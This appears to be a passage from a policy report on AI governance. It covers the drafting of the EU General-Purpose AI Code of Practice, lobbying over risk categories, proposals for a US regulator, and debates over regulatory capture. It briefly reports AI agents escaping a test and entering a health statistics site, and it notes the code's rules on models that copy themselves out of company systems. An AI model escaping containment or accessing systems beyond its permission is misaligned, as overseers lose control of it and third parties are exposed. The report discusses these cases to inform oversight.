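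The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is meant to do both. It singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that affect the EU market significantly and can spread widely. These include risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so legislators decided that A's and C's worries both matter. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

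The Act doesn't specify how a company should do all this. Two private European standards bodies are writing the technical standards and may need up to three years, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides guidance until then.

### How the EU drafted its code

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and its *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) names them and their four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with identifying systemic risks, technical safeguards and company governance. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired the technical group. Markus Anderljung, who had welcomed the Partnership on AI's guidance in 2023, was a vice-chair of the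 governance group.

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened the process online on 30 September 2024. There were nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission. The chairs then published a draft, collected comments in writing and at meetings, and decided what to change in the next draft. The European Commission (2024) reports that participants at the November meetings could speak, question the chairs and answer their polls. In separate workshops, the chairs also met the companies that make the models.

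A second draft followed on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July, more than two months late. In a closing message republished in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by CEPIC, a picture-industry association, the AI Office counted 18 meetings, more than 1,600 pieces of feedback and more than 1,400 stakeholders. The Commission usually puts the number of stakeholders at about 1,000.

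The Partnership on AI joined all four working groups and commented on several drafts. In 2023 it had chosen the participants and published the result, but this time it was one of hundreds of advisers. The chairs decided what to write, and the Commission and a board of member states decided whether to accept it.

### What happened to discrimination and loss of control

The chairs had to list the risks that every developer of a very advanced model must assess. The table shows how they handled three kinds of risk. "Mandatory" means that a company must treat the risk as systemic, whatever its own view.

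| Draft | Large-scale discrimination | Loss of control | Privacy violations and sexual abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Mandatory | Mandatory | Privacy optional; abuse images an open question |
| Second, December 2024 | Mandatory, except for intentional misuse | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Companies must consider them |
| Third, March 2025 | Optional | Mandatory | Optional |
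| Final, July 2025 | Companies must consider it | Mandatory | Companies must consider them |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* introduced the separate, weaker list of "additional risks for consideration". Companies could then ask the chairs to move a risk onto it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, describes confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for discrimination to be moved there, and the third draft moved it.

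The timing suggests that lobbying worked, but the chairs might have moved discrimination even without hearing from Google. Their reason could have been that the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced models, while much simpler software can also discriminate. Critics could answer that the Act also names fundamental rights, and that the chairs had twice included discrimination under the same definition.

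The final text lists four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, confirms that these four are mandatory and that companies must identify others case by case. To do this, a company first lists risks that its model might pose to health, safety, security, rights or society. It must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power. It then studies each risk and decides whether it is systemic.

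Suppose employers use Heron to sort job applications, and it marks down women. Heron's developer has to consider discrimination, but could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models because far weaker ones have sorted applications unfairly for years. If that argument holds, the developer has no further duties on discrimination under this part of the code. It could not use such an argument to drop cyberattacks from its assessment, even if Heron seemed bad at hacking.

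Torchio and Goodger welcome the final version of the EU code because they think it no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. That is true only after a company has decided that a risk is systemic. Even then, the company must set measurable tiers for the four mandatory risks but may use other criteria for the rest. The Partnership on AI's map of risks included discrimination but left out loss of control. The EU code always covers C's main fear, but it covers A's only if the developer judges that risk to be systemic.

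### What a company that signs has to do

The *Safety & Security Chapter* contains ten commitments in its final text, which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has copied online. They cover a safety framework, risk identification, risk analysis, whether the risks are acceptable, safeguards, security, reports on each model, staff responsibilities, incidents and record-keeping.

Heron's developer would have to finish its framework at least two weeks before launch and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework must estimate when the company will have a model that passes the next risk tier. The company must then describe how each risk could lead to harm, test Heron, and estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be. It must leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed an ability or the safeguards may fail. If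 the risk is still unacceptable, the company may not continue to develop, sell or use Heron until it fixes the problem and reassesses the model.

This is the stop rule that the Partnership's guidance lacked. But each company decides how much risk is acceptable and has to defend its choice to the AI Office. Two companies could therefore set different limits and both comply, unless the AI Office rejected one of the limits.

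The security rules are more specific. The company must protect Heron against thieves inside and outside the company, including a team comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A company need not follow these rules for a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

After launch, the company must give outside evaluators free access to Heron's most capable version, to any written reasoning it produces, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. The code is clearer on this point than Altman's promise of embedded evaluators, which left open whether they could publish criticism. But the company can skip this access if Heron is similarly safe to a model that has already been through the process.

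Companies must also report serious incidents. The reporting period starts when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

| What the model helped to cause | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company | 5 days |
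| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian health statistics site in 2026 had entered a European one, and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had five days to tell the AI Office. The public might still have waited three months to learn of it, since under the code these reports go to officials.

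Torchio and Goodger see a larger gap before launch. A company doesn't have to submit its full report on a model until it puts the model on the market, and it can get another 15 business days if it supplies a shorter report at once. Heron could write its developer's training code for months before officials saw its test results. Torchio and Goodger want companies to send interim reports earlier, and they want to restore the chairs' rules protecting whistleblowers, which the final version dropped. The chairs of the safety chapter agree that existing law leaves gaps in this protection and have asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for staff who want to report a danger.

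### Who signed and what the Commission can do

In September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The International AI Safety Report gave two dozen or more for December 2025, and the Commission does not explain the difference. Many of the 21 are small companies to which the safety chapter probably doesn't apply. Z.AI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the 21.

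In early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a serious threat to AI innovation in Europe, and its chief lobbyist said it would not sign without major changes. The chairs made major changes, several in the direction companies wanted, but Meta still refused to sign. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The copyright rules are a plausible reason, because one non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry resisted them far more than the rules on risk.

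A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, still has to prove by other means that it obeys the Act. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. Signing makes this easier, and the AI Office has also promised signatories a year of grace for new models and more lenient treatment when it considers fines.

The Act's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only after one year for new models and two years for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to act on newer models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would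 be €1.5 billion, which is large enough to deter cheating if the AI Office has a reasonable chance of detecting it.

### The complaint about access

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving technology companies better access than everyone else. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and 15 American firms made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. Other participants attended crowded online meetings where, according to the two groups, they could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance for others to vote on. The chairs held a workshop for civil society only after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing that only minor changes were still possible. Critics in Tech Policy Press added that leading American companies had one-to-one meetings and saw the latest text when others could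 not.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants could take part through the same channels, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which offered model providers dedicated workshops and mentioned a plan to invite civil society to other workshops.

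Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence, which was that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some of those participants praised how open the process was but found the pace and technical detail hard to keep up with. Torchio and Goodger conclude that the Commission mostly managed the process skilfully, though it became less open in the last months.

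The two campaign groups also objected to the consultancies that helped run the process. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025), the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman because Wavestone had a partnership with Microsoft and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem.

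The dispute weakens the claim that advisers to a government have no veto. The law binds every developer, but the code is useful only if developers sign it, which gave them bargaining power. One civil society participant feared that the code would be "a joke" without their signatures, and thought the Commission wanted to concede just enough to get developers to sign. A legislature that put the same duties directly into law would have had less reason to make concessions, but would have found the duties harder to revise.

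### Three proposals for a regulator

In the summer of 2026, the heads of the three leading American labs each proposed a regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that all three wanted outside testing of frontier models before release and a body that could set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. The lab heads disagreed about how much power to give the government.

| | Amodei (Anthropic) | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Altman (OpenAI) |
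|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Who would run it | The US government | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A US-led international forum |
| Power over a release | Can block it from the first day | Voluntary review at first, perhaps a condition of market access later | Certifies companies and countries, which need approval for access to models and markets |

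If Heron failed a test of whether it helps with cyberattacks, Amodei's proposed agency could forbid the launch. In the early years of Hassabis's proposed organization, the developer could launch anyway and accept the bad publicity. Altman's proposed forum could refuse certification and threaten to cut the developer off from other markets, but the threat would work only if enough governments cooperated.

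Hassabis's proposal won the widest praise, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Altman called it thoughtful, and Musk called it "a good starting point". It also requires the least of companies at first, and three companies based their planned Standards Authority on it. Critics warned that all three schemes could lead to regulatory capture, where an industry controls the rules meant for it, and that small developers would struggle with certification.

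All three men also want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. If governments may choose between contested risks because their voters can remove them, that argument gives American officials no authority over a German hospital or a Kenyan data worker affected by the same model.

The US government already tests some models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept its testing voluntary. CAISI can warn a company about what it finds, but the agreements give it no power to stop a release.

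Axios reports that the administration nevertheless intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, because it feared cyberattacks. In public, officials still opposed anything like a licensing agency for AI. Supporters of legislation can fairly say that the US government already controls releases, but without settled rules for what a company must do to pass. Some states have their own laws, such as California's Senate Bill 53, but these cannot replace a national test.

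### A deadline for international red lines

Two non-profit organisations and a university research centre launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in September 2025. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international prohibitions that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Pachocki and Anthropic's head of information security signed as individuals, and Z.AI signed as a company.

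The organisers' examples of possible red lines were letting an AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, using AI for mass surveillance, and releasing without control an AI agent able to disrupt critical infrastructure by cyberattack. They argued that even rival governments could agree on such red lines because all of them want to avoid disasters that cross borders. They pointed out that the United States and China had already agreed on the nuclear one.

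But the campaign did not endorse any particular red line and left the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign. Governments would still have had to decide when a release is "uncontrolled" and who may inspect a foreign company's servers, and talks usually become difficult over questions like these.

Governments appear to have missed the deadline. The Paris Call of November 2026 came closest in time, but its first signatories included only six governments, far fewer than a worldwide prohibition would need. The nuclear agreement between the United States and China predates the campaign, so it isn't evidence that the campaign succeeded.

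### Whether regulators know enough, and soon enough

Developers object that officials will always know less about the models than the people who build them. The chairs of the EU's safety chapter partly agree. After nine months with the AI Office, they praised its staff but warned that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole AI Act team to 200.

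Governments can hire experts if they are willing to change how they recruit. The UK's AI Security Institute has attracted staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by head-hunting them, paying far more than government jobs usually do and making hiring decisions quickly. Torchio and Goodger put its staff at 250. But the institute has no regulations to enforce, and engineers who enjoy testing models may be less keen to check whether companies have filed the right reports.

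A regulator can also learn about more models than any one company's engineers can. Heron's developer knows its own model, but the AI Office receives reports on the models of every large company on the European market. If three developers describe the same weak safeguard, the office can see the pattern before any of them does, provided it has staff with time to read the reports.

The other common objection is that legislators fix rules in place before anybody knows which ones work. The AI Act's computing threshold, for example, covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but the chairs cite estimates that it will cover hundreds within a few years. They wrote the safety chapter for 5 to 15 companies. Unless the threshold changes, the chapter's rules could apply to many developers whose models are far from the frontier.

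Supporters of the EU's approach reply that it puts lasting general duties in the Act and leaves the methods, which should change, to the code. The Commission can raise the threshold without waiting for a new law. The chairs proposed reviewing their chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The drafters also tried to anticipate new dangers. A year before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, the code's final text counted AI models among the insiders who might steal a company's secrets, and it set a deadline for reporting any model that copied itself out of the company's systems.

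Two years is still a long time in a field where a company may find a new jailbreak any day. The code therefore requires many practices to be at least "state of the art", so that the duties become stricter as research advances. It defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best. If the AI Office doesn't have enough experts to judge for itself whether a company has fallen behind, it will probably have to ask the companies.

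## The case against convening

Regulators who have to ask companies what good practice is may end up with rules that suit the companies. Some campaigners refuse to take part because they think this danger is greater when nobody involved has legal power. Several rivals of the leading labs also object, but because they expect the rules to be strict enough to keep them out of the market.

### Companies dominate the process

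On 13 October 2020, the digital rights organisation Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI after about a year as a member. It had joined hoping to influence how companies behave. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly.

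Access Now also wrote that members' views were so far apart that the Partnership's publications were of little use to it. It wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership to support one. When it joined, it argued in *Artificial intelligence* that ethical principles are only a first step and need binding safeguards to go with them.

More than half of the Partnership on AI's 100-odd members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Even so, the Partnership took no position on facial recognition, which Amazon and Microsoft sold and the American Civil Liberties Union and other members campaigned to ban. It had opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial, but that position probably did less harm to its largest members'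 businesses. Amazon and Microsoft suspended facial recognition sales to US police in June 2020, during nationwide protests. The timing suggests that the protests influenced them more than the Partnership did.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that her organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said it chose issues where it could have the most impact. As signs of progress, she cited Facebook and Microsoft joining a challenge to detect deepfakes, and said the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced several companies, though she would not name all of them. Her point about time was reasonable in 2020, but outsiders could not check her claim about influence.

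The complaint goes well beyond AI. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 initiatives in which companies and civil society groups jointly set standards that affect human rights, for products from palm oil to toys. The non-profit, which began at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, drew on a decade of research. Its staff had interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules.

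| Subject | What MSI Integrity found |
|---|---|
| Membership | 98% of governing bodies with a published membership included both companies and civil society, but only 13% included the people affected |
| Monitoring | Most initiatives required no unannounced inspections, and only half of those that monitored their members published the reports |
| Discipline | Of 18 initiatives able to discipline members, 11 listed those they had suspended or expelled |
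| Remedy | Almost a third had no complaints procedure, and only 7 of the 27 that had one disclosed the outcomes of particular complaints |
| Results | Only 5 of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect in the past five years |

Civil society groups had seats but little power, because they usually needed companies' votes to pass a reform and long procedures exhausted the groups with the least money. MSI Integrity's *A Decade of Research Finds Systemic Failures* (2020) cites certified tea produced by workers who earned as little as 14 US cents a day. MSI Integrity concluded that multi-stakeholder initiatives cannot hold companies accountable, though they can be good places to learn, experiment and build trust.

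The study gives stronger evidence about procedures than about results. It did not compare, for example, certified farms with similar farms outside any scheme, so it shows that few initiatives can prove they work, not that they make no difference. Bennett Freeman, who had helped to found or lead four such initiatives, wrote in *Rethinking MSIs*, published by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, that it is hard to prove that an abuse did not happen. He also argued that the founders meant the initiatives to supplement governments that would not act, not replace them. Freeman was defending his own work, but he admitted serious flaws in it, such as the absence of trade unions from the board of a labour rights initiative.

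An AI protocol has some advantage because a handful of developers should be easier to inspect than thousands of farms. But all 40 initiatives had at least some procedure for checking or reporting on their members, and the Partnership's guidance for developers has none. Disappointed civil society groups may not help by leaving, since MSI Integrity found that corporate interests became more dominant as such groups withdrew.

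### The most reluctant member sets the level

Suppose four developers are negotiating how many weeks outsiders should have to test a model before launch. The longest periods they would accept are 2, 6, 8 and 10 weeks. If everyone has to agree, the text can require two weeks at most. In general, if sᵢ is the strictest rule that member i would accept, the strictest rule the group can adopt is

s* = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

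The political scientist Arild Underdal used what he called the law of the least ambitious program to explain weak agreements between states. When every party must consent, an agreement can go no further than the least ambitious party will accept, so adding members can weaken it but never strengthen it. If one member will accept no more than two weeks, a nurses' union that wants 20 would leave the text at two, while another developer that refuses any fixed period would bring it down to zero. By this reasoning, a broad convening will tend to produce a weaker text than a small group of willing companies.

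Campaigners also have a minimum they will accept. If the union refused to sign anything under four weeks, no number of weeks would suit everyone, and the developers could carry on without the union. Access Now was in roughly this position, because the least it would accept on facial recognition was a ban, and companies selling the technology were unlikely to agree to one.

Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, point out that the law assumes every party has a veto, cares only about its own gains, and will act independently if the talks fail. Underdal himself later added that a party has a real veto only if the others cannot do without it. In the example, three developers could leave out the most reluctant one and agree on six weeks. But if that company launched a month before them, they might no longer be willing to wait so long.

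Majority voting would remove the veto, but groups often avoid it. In a database of environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus accounts for 47% of the formal decision rules and 79% of those used in practice. The EU avoided the problem by letting independent chairs write its code.

The order of the votes can also matter. Suppose one developer's first choice is four weeks, the others want ten, and all of them would rather have either rule than none. If the group votes on four weeks first, the others can veto it, knowing that the reluctant developer will then accept ten. If it votes on ten first, the reluctant developer can veto that and get four. Unanimity can also protect an existing strict rule, because a single member can block its repeal. However, both effects depend on members staying in the group, and a company can leave a voluntary protocol at any time.

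Another way to get past the most reluctant member is to win over its allies with compensation. In the 1980s, the United Kingdom resisted European limits on pollution from large power plants. Other countries compensated the governments that had sided with it. This left the UK isolated, and it gave in.

A package deal can satisfy everyone by settling several disputes at once. Before the Bonn summit of 1978, other governments blamed German and Japanese budgets for a weak world economy, while the Germans complained about how much oil America imported. Putnam (1988) calls the package the leaders approved there the clearest case yet of a summit that left every participant happier. Such a deal works when the parties care about different things, as A, B and C did when they traded a bias audit for biological safeguards and a halt rule.

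Trading concessions works less well when every developer wants the same one, such as a shorter wait before launch. Civil society groups are also poorly placed to trade, because they have no launch to delay and no model to open to testers. They can mainly offer a company their approval or threaten to withdraw it.

Even a weak text may improve on what companies were doing before. A developer that used to give outsiders no time now gives them two weeks, and the other three can still give more. The Partnership's guidance allows for this by listing recommended practices above its baseline. But two weeks could become the accepted definition of responsible testing, and the company that used to allow ten weeks could cut back.

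### Talking while models ship

A company can earn much of civil society's approval by attending meetings, well before it changes anything. Customers and legislators rarely read the technical documents that follow. MSI Integrity found that over three-quarters of the initiatives it studied used words such as "sustainable", "fair" or "responsible" in their names or missions. Yet of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives, only one required companies to pay workers a living wage by a fixed date.

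Meanwhile, the companies keep releasing models. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, recalls that hundreds of people called for a pause in 2023 and the race continued. She suspects that Amodei's proposals of September 2026 may be an attempt to pre-empt regulation. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, makes a similar complaint about the White House Accord that followed, which leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to punish anyone. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, the United States still had no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

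Critics also doubt that companies will act on good intentions when they are competing. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. It argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, although scientific rivals may.

Some people reject the whole subject of the meetings. A deployment protocol covers how to release Heron safely, so it has little to offer someone who thinks nobody should build Heron's successor. In early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* on Malone News, a blog critical of the push for regulation. A few days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Kim's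 *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* quotes his charge that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Ya Libnan reports that some staff at both companies want to stop training new models entirely.

But people who want a halt also need an agreement, because an American ban would not stop developers elsewhere. A worldwide halt would require a treaty, so Underdal's law would apply. The most reluctant government would have even more power over a ban than the most reluctant company has over a testing period, because a single large country that kept developing AI could defeat the ban's purpose.

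It is also uncertain whether voluntary talks delay laws. California passed a law in 2025 based on the companies' own safety frameworks, and nobody can say whether it would have acted sooner without them. On 30 November 2026, Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases. A company trying to avoid regulation would not normally ask for this, but asking carries little risk when Congress seems unlikely to act.

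Delaying a model is more expensive. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and postponed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. This is the company's own account, and no shared text required the delay. The delay therefore supports the argument, made by many opponents of convening, that companies can slow down when they want to.

### Rules that protect the leading firms

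When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told them to "go ahead". In his post of 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and don't need anyone's permission to slow down. If they insisted on their preferred regulations first, he would see that as an attempt at regulatory capture.

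In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, supports his "cartel" accusation with two precedents. In the first, the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three bond-rating agencies in 1975 and never published how another firm could qualify. The agencies earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In the second, European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules in 1985 by arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous for others to decide who could sell and service them.

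The rating agencies are the more useful comparison because embedded evaluators could have the same conflict of interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, states that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If so, Accenture has a lot of money to lose by displeasing the company it evaluates.

Even honest rules can favour large companies if the cost of following them is fixed. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, and half of revenue for a start-up with $10 million. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues for product liability instead, because what a company pays depends on the harm its products do. The article also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved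 a new major carrier.

One answer is to exempt small companies. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy in October 2025, after it supported California's Senate Bill 53. *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, in The Decoder, reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that he thought simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everybody. Such thresholds largely meet the objection about the cost of audits for young companies. But Sacks also worries about the many small custom models that businesses use, and safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that users can download and alter. Exempting all small models would leave that danger unaddressed, but covering them would impose the costs Sacks describes.

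Thresholds help large developers of open-weight models even less. These companies can afford an audit, but a protocol that required every developer to be able to withdraw its models would amount to a ban on open release. The leading labs might welcome such a ban. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told the site that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but that their businesses are vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

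Some open-weight developers support safety rules. Z.AI, for example, helped write a risk framework for open-weight models and signed the 2025 call for international red lines. The critics also have interests of their own, since Cohere competes with the labs it accuses and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

Gomez's objection also applies mainly to rules written by a few leading companies. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports his view that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. In November, Cohere signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised some independent testing and early warnings, and agreed to shut down systems that go wrong. Similarly, Brookings'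 *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that governments accept the companies' offer of common standards only if civil society and governments help set them.

Including smaller developers would make a cartel less likely, but if each of them also had a veto, the rules could be only as strict as the most reluctant one would accept.

### What would show that a process is captured

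Much of the evidence that organisers offer cannot show whether companies have captured a process. A long list of civil society members, for example, is nearly as likely in a captured process as in a working one. How much an observation should change our minds depends on the ratio

P(observation | working process) ÷ P(observation | captured process)

Suppose 80% of working processes and 70% of captured ones had a varied membership. The ratio would be about 1.1, and we would learn almost nothing from the membership list. Now suppose that in half of the working processes and 5% of the captured ones, a company delayed a launch because of a requirement it had argued against. The ratio would be 10. These percentages are invented, but the second observation is clearly the better test, because a company that controlled the text would have removed the requirement.

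Outsiders could look for signs of influence if the organisers published each draft, who asked for each change and who opposed it. Civil society groups may have influenced the EU code, since the chairs restored companies' duty to consider discrimination after holding a workshop for these groups. The timing doesn't prove that the groups caused the change, because the chairs also received hundreds of other comments.

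Once the text is finished, we can use the gaps that MSI Integrity counted as tests. Outsiders should be able to read the audits, the outcomes of complaints and the names of suspended members. An empty list of suspensions could mean that everyone complied or that nobody checked, so the audits matter most. To test for entrenchment, we would also need to know whether the rules made the leading companies do anything new, and whether a smaller competitor had managed to comply.

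The evidence about the Partnership in 2020 is thin, but on these tests it leans towards capture. It took no position on a product that two of its largest members sold, and it rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. One example of a company that had changed a product against its own commercial interest and was willing to be named would have been a much better answer to Access Now than the deepfake challenge.

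## Can people who disagree about risks sign the same text?

People who disagree about AI's risks have signed the same text many times. Between July 2023 and November 2026, companies, governments and scientists signed at least nine documents on how to develop, study or release AI. Their most common promise was that developers would describe their models publicly, and several texts also call for some testing by outsiders. None of the nine sets a limit on risk that applies to every developer, and none contains a penalty.

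| Text | Who convened it | Who signed | Risks it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | US government | 7 companies at first, 16 in the end | Biological and cyber misuse, theft of models, bias, privacy |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | UK government | 28 countries and the EU | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation, loss of control, bias, privacy |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | UK and South Korea | 16 companies at first | "Severe" risks, which each company specifies |
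| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | AI Industry Alliance of China | 17 Chinese companies | Safety and security in general |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | France and India | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | Unequal access, concentrated markets, jobs, energy use |
| Singapore Consensus, May 2025 | Singapore, with AI scientists | Researchers, as individuals | Misuse, malfunction and loss of control |
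| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | India | More than 80 countries | Mainly unequal access to AI, with some attention to security |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | President Trump | 6 companies | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | President Macron | Governments, companies and civil society groups | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control |

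### From the first White House promises to New Delhi

In May 2023, President Biden and his vice president met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reports that the companies asked for a further meeting, on cybersecurity. Seven companies signed a set of promises that July. Eight others followed in September, and Apple joined later.

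FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* lists some of the companies' promises, including internal and external security tests, progress on sharing information, and technology to detect AI-generated content. The companies also promised to report publicly on what their systems can do. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* highlights the promises on biological weapons and on protecting model weights, including from the company's own staff. Protecting the weights was probably the easiest promise to make, because a stolen model costs its developer a lot of money whatever anyone thinks about catastrophe. The companies also agreed to support research on bias and privacy, so the text included something for A, who feared discrimination most in the earlier example.

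According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version that the September group signed, the companies meant to keep these promises until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". Congress had passed no such law by the time Biden's term ended.

The Bletchley Declaration had the widest range of signatories and risks of any such text at the time. The United States and China both signed it at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. It covers bias and privacy as well as biotechnology and loss of control, and it acknowledges that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. A, B and C could each have signed it without giving anything up, because it lists these dangers without attaching duties to them. The governments mainly agreed to keep studying the risks and to encourage developers to be open about how they measure and reduce them.

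The companies that signed in Seoul promised more. Salt's *World's Leading AI Companies Make Historic AI Safety Pledge* lists the first 16, which ranged from Amazon, Google and OpenAI to Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu, now called Z.AI. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to decide in advance how much severe risk would be intolerable, check that its safeguards keep the risk below that threshold, and give named people the responsibility and resources to do the work. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. This is the strictest promise in any of the nine texts, although each company sets its own threshold.

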